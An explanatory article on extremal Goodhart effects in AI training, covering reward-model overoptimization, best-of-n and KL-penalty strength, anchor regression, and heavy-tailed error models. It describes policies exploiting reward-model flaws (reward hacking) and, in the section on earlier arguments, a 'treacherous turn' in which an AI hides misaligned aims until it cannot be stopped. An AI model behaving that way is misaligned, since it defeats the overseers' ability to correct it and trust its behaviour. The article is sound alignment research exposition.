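# Extremal Goodhart effects: when a proxy objective fails only under stronger optimization than it was tested at

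## Proxies, goals and how optimization strength is measured

People often cannot measure what they want, so they choose or train things using a score that correlates with it. Within the range of cases they have examined, a higher score means a better result. Selecting much harder for the score produces cases outside that range, where the relation may be different, and the results can get worse while the score keeps rising. This failure is called extremal Goodhart. The idea comes from economics and applies to exam grades as much as to computers. It has become a practical concern in artificial intelligence because much of the training of a modern language model consists of changing the model until some score goes up.

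The goal is what the designer wants, expressed as a function that gives every outcome a value. The proxy is the score that the designer can compute and optimizes instead. Optimization strength is how hard the optimization process selects for outcomes with a high proxy score.

### A reward model that scores length

Suppose a company wants a chatbot to give helpful answers. Judging helpfulness takes a person who reads carefully and checks facts, which is too slow and expensive to do at every step of training. Developers therefore train a second network, called the reward model, to predict people's judgements, and they use its predictions as the proxy. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* describes this approach. People see two answers to the same question and pick one, and training adjusts the reward model until the answers people picked tend to score higher. In the usual version, the Bradley–Terry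 model, the gap between two scores determines the predicted probability that people would pick the higher-scoring answer, so a gap of 1 gives a probability of 73%.

In this field, a "policy" is a model seen as a rule for producing outputs. The base policy is the chatbot before anyone optimizes it against the reward model.

Suppose that in the comparisons the longer answer was always the better one. A reward model could fit these data well by rewarding length, and this would cause no problems while the chatbot's answers stayed close in length to those in the data. But training for a high score makes the answers longer, and at some point beyond the data extra length stops helping. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) use this as their example of extremal Goodhart in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They also saw the problem in other experiments, where optimized models wrote very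 long answers even when people would have preferred a short one.

Real data are messier than the example. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, studied 19,600 human comparisons of answers to open-ended questions. People had preferred the longer answer in only 55.7% of the pairs. Yet a reward model trained on those pairs gave scores that correlated at 0.72 with length, across sets of eight answers to the same question. Reinforcement learning against this reward model (repeatedly adjusting the chatbot towards answers that score well) increased the average answer from 100 tokens, or word pieces, to 230. Among answers of similar length, only about 2% of the gain in score remained. Length was a weak guide to quality from the start, and the reward model weighted it far more heavily than the data warranted. Length was still of some use as a guide, since a chatbot trained on a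 reward for length alone, with a target length to stop it running on, beat the base policy in 56% of simulated comparisons, against 58% for the one trained on the reward model. The judges in those comparisons were language models, which may themselves favour longer answers.

Length bias in reward models no longer always favors longer answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) gave five reward models school mathematics problems with a wrong answer, a correct answer of about 170 words and a padded correct answer of about 480. An older reward model did no better than chance at telling the short correct answer from the wrong one, but picked the padded correct answer at a high rate. Several newer models penalized padding so heavily that they ranked concise wrong answers above padded correct ones. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference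 for long answers, and seem to have overcorrected.

### Goodhart's law and its four kinds

Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy in 1975, stated that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it for purposes of control. The version most people know is snappier: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Neither wording explains how the collapse happens, and it can happen in several ways. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four:

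- Regressional Goodhart: selecting on an imperfect proxy also selects for its errors, so the winner is worse than its score suggests.
- Extremal Goodhart: selection pushes outcomes into a region where the observed relation between proxy and goal no longer holds.
- Causal Goodhart: someone intervenes to raise the proxy, and the intervention itself breaks the link with the goal.
- Adversarial Goodhart: another agent, with different aims, exploits the fact that someone is selecting on the proxy.

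A single case often involves more than one kind of Goodhart effect. Gao and colleagues, for example, also use answer length to illustrate causal Goodhart. If informative answers tend to be both long and good, padding an answer of any length makes it longer without adding information.

The most important distinction here is between regressional and extremal Goodhart. In the standard regressional model, the proxy is the goal plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. Selecting for a higher proxy score then raises the goal score on average, but by less than the proxy score rises. If the goal and the noise have equal variance, each extra point of proxy score adds an average of half a point to the goal score. A designer who faces only this problem should keep optimizing but expect a smaller gain than the proxy shows. If the goal score falls, the cause must be either noise that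 isn't normally distributed or another kind of Goodhart. Gao and colleagues expect extremal Goodhart to be the main kind for reward models.

Manheim and Garrabrant divide extremal Goodhart into two forms. In one, which they call model insufficiency, the proxy simplifies the true relation but is accurate enough in the observed range. They model this as M(s) = G(s) + G′(s), where s is the outcome, M is the proxy, G is the goal and G′ is the error from simplifying. Typically, someone fits a straight line or a low-order curve because the higher-order terms are tiny in the observed range, and selection then moves outcomes to where those terms are no longer tiny.

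As an invented example, suppose an answer's true quality is ℓ − 0.1ℓ², where ℓ is its length in hundreds of tokens. Quality rises up to 500 tokens and then falls. If all the observed answers are between 50 and 150 tokens long, the straight line 0.8ℓ + 0.1 fits well over that range, with an error of at most 0.025. At 500 tokens, however, the line gives 4.1 when the true quality is 2.5, and at 1,000 tokens it gives 8.1 when the true quality is zero.

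The other form is a change of regime. The proxy may be exactly right in the observed region, but beyond some boundary a different relation applies:

G = M + x where M ≤ a, and G = M + y where M > a.

Manheim and Garrabrant give two examples involving wind. In the first, an instrument may read too low once the wind exceeds what it was designed to measure, so this measurement error changes the relation between measured wind speed and storm damage at the highest speeds. In the second, the actual relation between height and wind speed is different above the atmospheric boundary layer, the air nearest the ground, than within it. Someone who learned the rule near the ground and uses it to pick ever greater heights will eventually leave the layer where it holds.

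If x and y are constants, this simple model produces only a step. If y is less than x, the goal score drops at the boundary and then rises again with the proxy. A lasting decline would also require the slope to change.

Whether people can foresee a divergence depends a good deal on which of the two forms it takes. Under model insufficiency, a small bend is already present in the observed range, and more data or a more flexible model might detect it. In the invented example, this would mean noticing an error of 0.025. Under a change of regime, there is nothing to detect beforehand, because observations below *a* carry no information about *y*.

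### Measures of optimization strength

Almost any setting that makes the optimizer push harder can measure optimization strength. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) requires only that increasing the setting raises both the expected proxy score and the distance from the base policy. The turning point is the setting's value beyond which the goal score falls while the proxy score and distance keep rising.

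The simplest such setting is n in best-of-n sampling. The base policy produces n answers to a question, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. The method is crude and requires no retraining, but OpenAI found that with n = 64 it outperformed reinforcement learning for WebGPT, a model that answered questions by browsing the web.

The standard measure of distance from the base policy is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is the average, over the optimized policy's own answers y, of log(π(y)/π_base(y)), the logarithm of how much more likely y has become. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. If someone keeps drawing from the base policy until an answer lands in some favoured set, and the base policy lands there with probability p, the KL divergence is −log p. Ten nats therefore corresponds to selecting for a set that the base policy lands in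 about once in 22,000 draws.

For best-of-n there is a formula:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

Let u be an answer's rank by proxy score among the base policy's possible answers, scaled from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. For a single draw, u is uniformly distributed, while for the best of n draws it has density n·uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence of best-of-n from the base policy is the average of log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) under that density, which is log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. The average of log u is −1/n, so the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. This is 6.91 − 1.00, or about 6 nats, for n = 1,000, and 11.00 − 1.00, or 10 nats, for n = 60,000.

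| Answers compared (n) | KL divergence in nats | Same distance as keeping only the top |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1 in 1.9 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 1 in 24 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 1 in 370 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 1 in 22,000 |

Sixty times as much sampling therefore buys four more nats, so best-of-n is an expensive way to optimize hard.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula, which many papers treat as exact, is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. However large n gets, selection can at most pick the better output every time, so the KL divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is close to the true value when the same answer is unlikely to turn up twice, and their bound guarantees this closeness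 if every possible answer has a probability far below 1/n². Answers several paragraphs long will probably meet that condition even for large n, but yes-or-no answers won't.

In reinforcement learning, the natural measure of optimization strength is the number of training steps. Each step updates the policy produced by the previous one, so the changes accumulate. Gao and colleagues found that KL divergence from the initial policy grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Doubling the steps therefore about quadruples the KL divergence, whereas doubling a large n in best-of-n sampling adds only about 0.7 nats.

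Developers often limit optimization by training the policy to maximize the expected proxy score minus β times the KL divergence from the base policy, so a larger β means weaker optimization. The optimal policy multiplies the base policy's probability for each answer by exp(r/β), where r is the answer's score, and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. If two answers' scores differ by 1, the odds of the better-scoring one rise by a factor of 2.7 at β = 1 and by a factor of 22,000 at β = 0.1. When Singhal and colleagues raised β from 0.04 to 0.12, the average answer length fell from 230 tokens to 120.

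However, a value of β can only be interpreted relative to the scale of the reward. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that multiplying all rewards by some number has the same effect as dividing β by it, so two teams that both report β = 0.05 may be optimizing at very different strengths. Training recipes also differ in how they use the penalty. *DAPO* (2025), a recipe for training models to reason at length, drops it on the grounds that such models move far from their starting point anyway. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) keeps it but occasionally replaces the reference policy with a recent copy of the model in training. The penalty then measures the distance from that copy, so a small penalty no longer shows that the model is near its original base policy.

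Model size is the least direct measure of optimization strength. Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same reward model, and the goal score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both. This suggests that the larger policy did not find the proxy's weak spots sooner. However, the comparison covers only two sizes, and a larger model given tools and a long task might behave differently from one writing a single answer.

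### Why KL divergence cannot compare methods

KL divergence counts every change in the policy's behaviour, including changes that have nothing to do with the proxy, so it doesn't put all these settings on one scale, and 10 nats of reinforcement learning doesn't equal 10 nats of best-of-n. Suppose training leaves a chatbot opening every answer with a stock phrase that the base policy used once in a thousand answers, and changes nothing else. The policy has moved 6.9 nats, as far as best-of-n with n around 2,700, but its scores may not have improved at all. Conversely, Gao and colleagues note that a very small but well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially with only a small KL divergence.

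Best-of-n uses little KL divergence because it only selects on the proxy score, whereas reinforcement learning also causes a lot of incidental drift. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the goal score and to ruin it. A turning point in nats therefore applies only to the method that produced it. OpenAI reported that reinforcement learning on tasks such as summarization typically reached about 10 nats before the goal score started to fall, but this doesn't show that best-of-n is safe up to n = 60,000, where it also reaches about 10 nats. The two methods looked more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted the goal score against the proxy score, although reinforcement learning still peaked at a higher goal score. The proxy score can't serve as a universal scale either, because its units are specific to one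 reward model.

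## The argument that stronger optimization is a shift in distribution

The usual argument for expecting extremal Goodhart treats stronger optimization as a change of population. A statistical rule that works for one population can fail for another. For example, a well-built model that predicts illness accurately in one hospital may do badly in a hospital with older patients. Similarly, a heavily optimized policy produces different outcomes from a lightly optimized one, so a proxy checked only under light optimization may fail under heavy optimization.

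The argument has four premises:

1. Optimizing a proxy at strength b multiplies the base policy's probability for each outcome by exp(b × proxy score), then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. A larger b therefore gives a different distribution of outcomes.
2. Training and testing cover strengths only up to some limit.
3. If two possible goals give nearly the same results at every strength up to that limit, nobody can tell from data gathered there which of them the proxy is serving.
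4. Two such goals may still give very different results beyond the limit.

This means only that good results up to the highest optimization strength tested don't by themselves show that the proxy is safe to optimize harder. Whether it will fail, and at what strength, depends on the particular goal and proxy.

### How reweighting moves the goal score

The KL penalty produces exactly this reweighting, with b equal to 1/β, where β is the weight on the penalty. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, compares this to the logit models that economists use to describe choices. When b is large, nearly all the probability goes to the highest-scoring answers.

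Best-of-n has the same form. The winning answer's rank u has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, which equals n·exp((n − 1)·log u), so best-of-n reweights by the logarithm of the rank instead of by the score, with strength n − 1. Reinforcement learning fits this form only roughly, because of its incidental drift and because developers usually stop it before it reaches the optimal policy.

There is a simple rule for what reweighting does to the goal. Let p(x) be the base probability of outcome x, G(x) its goal score and r(x) its proxy score. The average goal score at strength b is

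E_b[G] = Σ p(x)·G(x)·exp(b·r(x)) / Σ p(x)·exp(b·r(x)),

and differentiating with respect to b gives

dE_b[G]/db = Cov_b(G, r).

The right-hand side is the covariance of goal and proxy among the outcomes that the policy produces at strength b. Replacing G with r turns it into a variance, which is never negative, so the average proxy score cannot fall as b rises. The average goal score rises while the covariance is positive and reaches its turning point when the covariance reaches zero. A developer who finds a high correlation between proxy and goal on the base policy's outputs therefore knows that the goal score rises at first, but not whether it keeps rising as b increases.

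Gans shows one way this can happen. Suppose the proxy score is αq + (1 − α)s, where q is an answer's true quality and s is some irrelevant feature that the human judges happened to reward. The reweighting then favours answers with high s as well as high quality, and the effect of s can come to dominate as optimization gets stronger. In an invented example, let α = 0.8. Half of the base policy's answers are good and plain (q = 1, s = 0), and almost all the others are bad and plain (both zero). One in a thousand is bad but flashy (q = 0, s = 5). The three kinds of answer score 0.8, 0 and 1. Good answers make up 50% of the total at b = 0 and 98.5% at b = 10, so a developer who stopped testing there would have good reason to be satisfied. Their share falls to 55% at b = 30 and 2% at b = 50.

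The claim that nobody can tell two such goals apart is true only for finite data. Reweighting can't create an outcome that the base policy had no chance of producing, so if two goals disagree about an outcome that will matter at high strength, they already disagree about it at b = 0, where it has a tiny weight. In the usual cases the average goal score is an analytic function of b, so its exact values between b = 0 and b = 0.1 would determine the whole curve. But in practice people estimate the curve from a limited number of judged outputs, and at that precision very different curves can look the same at low b.

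### Two goals that look alike under weak optimization

Suppose each outcome is a single number x, the base policy's outcomes follow a standard normal distribution, and the proxy is x itself. Multiplying the normal density by exp(bx) gives another normal density with the same spread and a mean of b. Its KL divergence from the base policy is b²/2.

Consider two goals a designer might have had. Goal A is x − x²/8, so raising x helps less and less and eventually does harm. Goal B is x when x is at most 4, and x − 20 when x is above 4. The average gain over the base policy is b − b²/8 for goal A. For goal B, it is b minus 20 times the probability that x exceeds 4, apart from a negligible correction for the base policy's own failures.

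| Strength b | KL divergence in nats | Gain in goal A | Gain in goal B | Share of outcomes above 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 1 in 740 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.50 | 1.55 | 1 in 44 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 1.88 | −0.17 | 1 in 6 |
| 4 | 8 | 2.00 | −6.00 | 1 in 2 |
| 8 | 32 | 0 | −12.00 | almost all |

The proxy fails under weaker optimization for goal B than for goal A, even though it looks safer for goal B when optimization is weak. On the base policy's outcomes, it correlates at 0.994 with goal B and 0.985 with goal A. Goal B also gains more at b = 1 and slightly more at b = 2. But goal B peaks just below b = 2 and has lost all its gain by b = 3, while goal A improves until b = 4 and doesn't return to its starting level until b = 8.

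Goal A's failure is much easier to detect in advance than goal B's. With goal A, the gap between proxy and goal is x²/8, which averages 0.125 at b = 0 and 0.25 at b = 1. If somebody could score outcomes on the true goal, about a hundred at each setting would be enough to see the gap growing. A parabola through the gains at b = 0, 0.5 and 1 would correctly put the turning point at 4, because the gain in goal A is a parabola. With goal B, a hundred outcomes at b = 1 would most likely include no failures. It takes about 2,200 to have a 95% chance of seeing one, and about 95,000 if the outcomes come from the base policy. The failures lower the average at b = 1 by only 0.027.

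Goal A is a case of model insufficiency and goal B a change of regime. Whether the divergence is gradual or sudden therefore depends on where the error lies: across the range that the base policy often visits, or in a region that it hardly ever reaches. People who reply that the divergence is gradual are right about goal A, and the question for a real reward model is which kind of error it has. (Heavy-tailed errors behave differently again.)

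The curve has no jump, even for goal B. The goal itself drops at a single point, but every policy produces a spread of outcomes, so the average falls gradually over a range of strengths. Closely spaced tests would detect the decline, but a team that doubled the strength between tests, from 1 to 2 to 4, would see gains of 0.97, 1.55 and −6. How abrupt a failure looks therefore depends partly on how far apart the tests are.

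### Earlier versions of the argument

People made this argument well before there were experiments on reward models. In *Robustness to Scale* (2018), Garrabrant, who also helped name the four kinds of Goodhart effect, asked whether a plan for building a safe AI system would still work if the system became much more capable. A design is "robust to scaling up" if its safety does not depend on the system being too weak to cause trouble. One way to check is to imagine that the system has maximized whatever it is optimizing for, and ask whether the result would be acceptable.

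This test is useful but crude. It catches goal A, which becomes arbitrarily bad as x grows, but it doesn't show that the trouble starts at b = 4. It misses goal B, which equals x − 20 when x is above 4 and so rises with x again. The imagined maximum looks fine, even though the average result is worse than no optimization for every b from about 3 to 20. In *Robustness to Scale*, Garrabrant allows that people may have to rely on systems that fail the test, and in that case advises taking care "not to push them too far". Garrabrant was worried partly about speed, expecting capabilities to grow a lot, possibly in large steps, which would leave little time to notice a decline.

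Arbital's *Context disaster*, an entry in an online reference work about AI alignment, starts with the philosopher John Danaher's objection that engineers can test an AI in a constrained environment and release it only if it behaves well. The entry responds by comparing testing to sampling from a barrel. Random draws from barrel A give statistical guarantees about further draws from barrel A, but none about barrel B. The entry acknowledges that draws from one barrel can still be informative about the other if the two are similar, but claims that weak and strong AI systems differ in specific, foreseeable ways that make the inference doubtful.

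The main difference Arbital describes is that a stronger AI has more actions to choose from. Let U be the AI's objective and V what people value, with V set to zero for not running the AI. While the AI is weak, it picks the policy with the highest U it can find in a narrow set Π₁. Later it picks from a larger set Π₂. The failure occurs when the policy it picks from Π₁ has positive V but the one it picks from Π₂ has negative V, although U hasn't changed. The entry's example is an AI whose objective is to make people smile. A weak one can only do this by being useful, but a stronger one might administer drugs or cover everything in tiny pictures of smiling faces.

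Giving a system new options creates a stronger form of the problem than reweighting does. When b rises, the policy shifts towards outcomes that the base policy could already produce, however rarely. With goal B, testers would eventually find a failure if they looked at enough samples. But if a system gets a new tool, or works out a method it couldn't carry out before, the bad outcome may have had no chance of occurring in testing, so no number of test samples would reveal it. Testers would have to give the system the new options in a safe setting, or reason about what it would do with them.

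*Context disaster* also discusses the "treacherous turn", in which an AI knows that its aims differ from its programmers' and behaves well until they can no longer stop it. Good behaviour in tests would then be hardly any evidence of good aims, since an AI with bad aims would show it too. But the distribution-shift argument doesn't require deception, because the smile-maker causes trouble even if it has no idea that anyone would object.

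The examples of the barrels and of the narrow and wide sets of policies show only that the proxy and the goal could diverge. *Edge instantiation* (Yudkowsky, 2016) gives a reason to expect that they will. The highest-scoring solution to a problem tends to lie at an extreme of what is possible, because anything the score leaves out can be changed to raise the score. For example, if the score is the number of smiling faces made from a fixed amount of material, and nobody specified their size, the highest-scoring solution makes each face as small as possible. Typical examples of what people wanted are less extreme and score lower.

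Simple patches tend to replace one failure with another. In Yudkowsky's example, somebody tells an AI to fill a cauldron with water, and it floods the building because more water scores higher. Forbidding it to move more than 50 kilograms leads it to build other machines that move the water. Giving the maximum score for any cauldron holding at least four buckets of water doesn't help, because the AI can still raise its probability of success from 99.9% to 99.99% by repeatedly refilling the cauldron.

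This reasoning is weak because it concerns the maximum. Yudkowsky presents it as a hypothesis about advanced systems and expects the problem to be much milder in weaker ones. A chatbot 10 nats from its base policy is very far from the maximum of its reward model. Edge instantiation makes a turning point likely somewhere between that point and the maximum, but does little to locate it.

### A guarantee up to a stated strength

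Statisticians have studied a milder version of the problem, in which future data differ from the training data in the same ways as the training data differ among themselves, but to a greater degree. *Anchor regression* (Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues, 2019) gives a method for fitting a predictor with a guarantee that holds for shifts up to a chosen size. This guarantee is the closest thing in statistics to what a developer would want from a reward model.

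The task is to predict a target Y from measurements X with a linear rule. A hidden variable H may affect both. The method also needs an "anchor", a variable that influences the others but is not influenced by them, such as the batch an experiment was run in or the hospital a patient came from. The anchor divides the training data into environments that differ somewhat.

For any candidate rule, the method takes the prediction errors and splits each one into two parts: the average error in its environment, and the rest. The loss is

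(mean square of the rest) + γ × (mean square of the environment averages).

Setting γ = 1 gives ordinary least squares, the standard way to fit a line. A larger γ penalizes rules that predict too high in some environments and too low in others. The fitted rule becomes less accurate on average over the training data but more consistent across environments.

The main theorem connects this penalty to shifts that nobody has seen yet. Let v be a shift that some outside force adds to the variables, and let M be the matrix that records how strongly the anchor A moves each of them. Then for every linear rule, the penalized loss equals the worst expected squared error over all shifts v that satisfy

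vvᵀ ⪯ γ·M·E[AAᵀ]·Mᵀ.

(The symbol ⪯ means that the right-hand side minus the left-hand side has no negative eigenvalues.) With a single anchor, this allows shifts in the direction the anchor moved the data, up to √γ times their typical size in training. Minimizing the penalized loss therefore gives the linear rule with the lowest worst-case loss over these shifts, and the choice of γ sets how strong they can be.

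Rothenhäusler and colleagues illustrate this with an anchor that is +1 or −1 with equal probability. X is the anchor plus H plus noise, and Y is X + 2H plus noise, with H and both noise terms standard normal. The true causal effect of X on Y is 1. Least squares gives a weight of 1.67 on X, because X also carries information about H. Anchor regression with γ = 5 gives 1.29. From these equations one can work out each rule's expected squared error when a shift of size t replaces the anchor:

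| Shift in X | Least squares (1.67) | Anchor regression, γ = 5 (1.29) | Causal effect (1.00) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.22 | 4.02 | 5.00 |
| 1 (as in training) | 3.67 | 4.10 | 5.00 |
| 2.24 (= √5) | 5.44 | 4.43 | 5.00 |
| 5 | 14.33 | 6.06 | 5.00 |
| 10 | 47.67 | 12.18 | 5.00 |

Least squares is the most accurate on data like the training data but does badly under strong shifts. The causal rule is equally accurate at any shift strength, but it is the least accurate of the three when nothing shifts. Anchor regression is guaranteed to have the lowest worst-case error for shifts up to 2.24, more than twice the size of any shift in training.

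By analogy, optimization strength could serve as the anchor. A team could collect human judgements on outputs at several low values of b, and fit the reward model with a penalty on any average error that changes with b. The value of γ would then determine how much harder the team could safely optimize. But this guarantee would hold only if reward models met conditions that they probably don't meet.

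The most important assumption is linearity. In the linear model, doubling a shift doubles the average error it causes, which lets the method extrapolate. For the two invented goals, the error grows faster. When b doubles from 1 to 2, the average amount by which goal A falls short of the proxy's gain grows fourfold, from 0.125 to 0.5. For goal B, it grows seventeenfold, from 0.027 to 0.455. A guarantee that assumes the error only doubles would be too optimistic in both cases.

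Using only true causes of the target does not remove this difficulty. Bühlmann (2018) explains in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness* that in a linear model the causal rule has the best worst-case performance under arbitrarily strong shifts, provided the shift neither acts directly on the target nor changes the mechanism that links the measurements to the target. Goals A and B meet both conditions, since a fixed formula turns x into the goal score at every strength. But a stable mechanism helps people extrapolate only if they know its shape, and people who have seen only small values of x have not observed what the formula gives for large ones.

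The direction of the shift also matters. Anchor regression protects only against shifts in directions that the training environments covered. When Rothenhäusler and colleagues shifted the hidden variable H instead of X, the causal rule did worse than all the others at every shift size, although shifts in X had not affected its performance.

Anchor regression also protects poorly against rare shifts. Londschien (2026), in *CVaR anchor regression protects against rare shifts*, gives an example where 90% of the training data have shifts of size 1 in one direction and 10% have shifts of size 3 in another. Because the method averages over environments, its protected region at γ = 1 is a circle with a radius of only 0.95. Covering the rare shifts takes γ = 10, which extends the circle to 3 in every direction and reduces accuracy on the common data. Londschien instead bases the penalty on the worst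 tenth of environments, which covers the rare shifts at γ = 1. A team with only a few strongly optimized policies in its data would have a similar problem with ordinary anchor regression, because it would give those policies little weight.

When people optimize a policy, the proxy determines the direction in which it moves. Nothing keeps the policy inside the protected region, where the direction would not matter because the theorem already allows for the worst shift. A KL penalty limits how far the policy moves but not in which direction. For example, if outcomes consist of many independent standard normal numbers, shifting their mean by a distance d produces a KL divergence of d²/2 nats in any direction. Suppose a reward model's training answers varied in length and tone but almost never contained invented citations. If the reward model happens to score answers with invented citations highly,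 optimization will move the policy towards them, and robustness to length and tone won't help.

### Training targets and learned goals

So far the proxy has been a score outside the system, such as a reward model, and the optimizer has been the training process. But many people who worry about extremal Goodhart fear a different case, such as the smile-making AI, in which training leaves a system with its own goal. That goal matches the designer's in familiar situations, but the system later pursues it with much greater capability.

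The distinction resembles one that AI safety researchers make between outer and inner alignment. Evan Hubinger defines outer alignment as the problem of finding a reward function such that a model that optimizes for it would be desirable, and inner alignment as the problem of ensuring that training produces a model that does optimize for it. A bad reward model is a failure of outer alignment, and a system that learned a goal other than the one in its reward function is a failure of inner alignment.

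Developers control how strongly a reward model is optimized. They choose b or the number of training steps, and they can stop or go back to an earlier version. With a learned goal, optimization strength comes from the system's own capability, which may increase because of further training for other purposes, better tools or more time to think. Developers may not know what the learned goal is, so they may not know there is anything to measure.

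Nearly all the measurements with a known true score, like those of Gao and colleagues, concern reward models. Applying them to learned goals requires several assumptions. The system must contain something that works like a score and choose its actions by searching for a high one. That score must contain errors like those of a reward model, which is plausible if the system acquired it from finite training in a limited range of situations. And greater capability must act like a larger b, optimizing the same score more strongly without correcting it.

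This last assumption is open to doubt, since a more capable system usually understands more, including what people want. *Robustness to Scale* makes a related point about systems in which one part proposes plans and another checks them for problems. The danger arises when the proposer becomes stronger relative to the checker. If both improve together, the effective strength of optimization may hardly change. But better understanding corrects a score only if the score depends on that understanding. An AI that aims to do what its users would approve of can use better predictions of their approval, while one that aims to produce smiles may keep producing them even if it understands that people wanted happiness.

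Alex Turner's *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* (2022) rejects the assumption that the system searches for a high score. It compares an agent that wants to make diamonds with one that wants its plans to be rated highly by a rater who estimates how many diamonds each plan will produce. The agent that wants high ratings has a reason to look for plans that fool the rater. To be safe, the rater would have to be right about every plan the agent could think of, and Turner is 95% confident that no rater will be. The agent that wants diamonds also rates its plans, but only as a means of getting diamonds, so it gains nothing from a plan that it overrates.

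Turner sees a reward function as a tool that shapes a network, much as a chisel shapes a statue without having to look like it. On this view, rewards matter because of the decision-making habits they reinforce in the situations that come up in training, so the score the function would give to a bizarre plan is irrelevant if that plan never comes up. Turner's main evidence is that humans came to value things such as friendship without becoming agents that maximize the output of their brains' reward circuits.

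This is a good reply to the claim that any flaw in a learned goal must lead to disaster, but a less convincing reason to expect no extremal Goodhart at all. An agent that wants diamonds still has to compare plans by how many diamonds it expects them to produce, and it learned what counts as a diamond from ordinary cases. It could settle on some easily made material that fits its concept of a diamond but not ours, without trying to fool itself. How likely this is depends on how widely it searches. Picking the best of five plans applies about 0.8 nats of selection, while picking the best of a million applies about 12.8. People mostly choose among a handful of options, so their example is reassuring mainly about agents that search as little as people do.

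Turner's reply also does not affect the results on reward models. Gao and colleagues measured what their policies produced, and the goal score fell whether or not the policies "wanted" a high reward. Turner does not dispute that an agent that actually maximizes a fixed score will exploit the score's errors. The disagreement is over whether training produces such agents.

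## Mathematical models of when a proxy fails

We can use a mathematical model to derive what strong optimization will do, but only by assuming how the proxy errs and how the optimizer searches. Under some assumptions, the goal score never starts to fall as optimization gets stronger. Under others, it shifts gradually from rising to falling, and in one model the shift is abrupt.

### Independent noise

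In the standard regressional model, with proxy r = G + Z and a normally distributed goal G and independent noise Z, the average goal score among outcomes with proxy score t is

E[G | r = t] = E[G] + (t − E[G] − E[Z]) × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(Z)).

Gao and colleagues prove this formula and an approximate version for noise confined to a very narrow range. The fraction at the end is the goal's share of the proxy's variance. It is always positive, so there is no turning point, however noisy the proxy is.

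For optimization with a KL penalty, the same conclusion holds far beyond normal distributions. The reweighting factor exp(b·r) splits into exp(b·G) × exp(b·Z), so goal and noise stay independent at every strength b. The covariance of goal and proxy therefore equals the variance of the goal, and the goal score never falls. Noise only makes the gain smaller, because part of the KL divergence goes into raising Z. With goal variance 1 and noise variance 4, for example, 8 nats of KL divergence raise the goal score by 1.8, compared with 4 for a noiseless proxy.

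No such guarantee holds for best-of-n if the noise isn't normal. Suppose a reward model is accurate except that it gives a random 1% of answers 10 extra points, whatever their quality, and that true quality follows a standard normal distribution. The best of 20 answers then has an average quality of 1.54. With 200 answers the average falls to 0.83, because the winner usually comes from the two or so answers that received the bonus. With 1,000 answers the average rises to about 1.5, because around ten answers receive the bonus and the best of them wins. Independent noise can therefore make quality fall as n grows, though in this example quality recovers when n is larger still.

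Khalaf and colleagues use a variation-diminishing property to prove a single-crossing result, in which the slope of the goal score changes sign once. The best-of-n curve cannot change direction more often than the goal does when outcomes are ordered by proxy score. If the goal rises and then falls in that ordering, the curve has at most one turning point. In the bonus example, the goal rises, drops and rises again, and so does the curve. Whether the curve turns also depends on the selection rule. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) gives a regularized variant whose performance does not decline as n grows, because it avoids answers that the base policy would rarely produce.

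Dependence between goal and noise does not by itself make the average goal score rise and then fall either. If the two are jointly normal, the average goal score is still a straight line in t, with slope (Var(G) + Cov(G, Z)) / Var(r). If the slope is negative, the proxy is harmful from the start. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) points out that when the slope is positive, the goal score grows without limit even though the correlation between proxy and goal among the selected outcomes goes to zero. A developer who relied only on that correlation would stop optimizing far too early.

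### Heavy-tailed errors

A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Financial returns are an example. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if the proxy score has a heavy tail under the base policy, some policies achieve an arbitrarily high average proxy score at an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base policy.

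The construction changes the base policy only slightly, by raising the probability of scoring above a high threshold t to c/t. Those rare outcomes score at least t, so they add at least about c to the average score. The KL divergence from the base policy is roughly c/t times the logarithm of the factor by which their probability increased. With a heavy tail, that logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence goes to zero as t rises.

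For example, suppose the base policy's score exceeds t with probability 1/t³. A policy that scores above 1,000 in 1% of its answers, and otherwise behaves as before, raises the average score by about 15 with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats from the base policy. Raising the threshold to 100,000 and lowering the share to 0.01% gives the same gain with a divergence of 0.0024 nats. Raising the average of a standard normal variable by 15 would require 112.5 nats. If the share shrinks slightly more slowly than 1/t as the threshold t rises, the average score grows without limit while the KL divergence approaches zero.

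A light-tailed goal's average hardly changes under such a policy, because the policy's KL divergence is tiny. The proxy score is enormous, but the goal score has returned to about its starting value. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", although the term describes the loss of all improvement, not active harm. They also prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of the goal, and the goal has no upper limit, the goal score grows without limit as the KL penalty shrinks.

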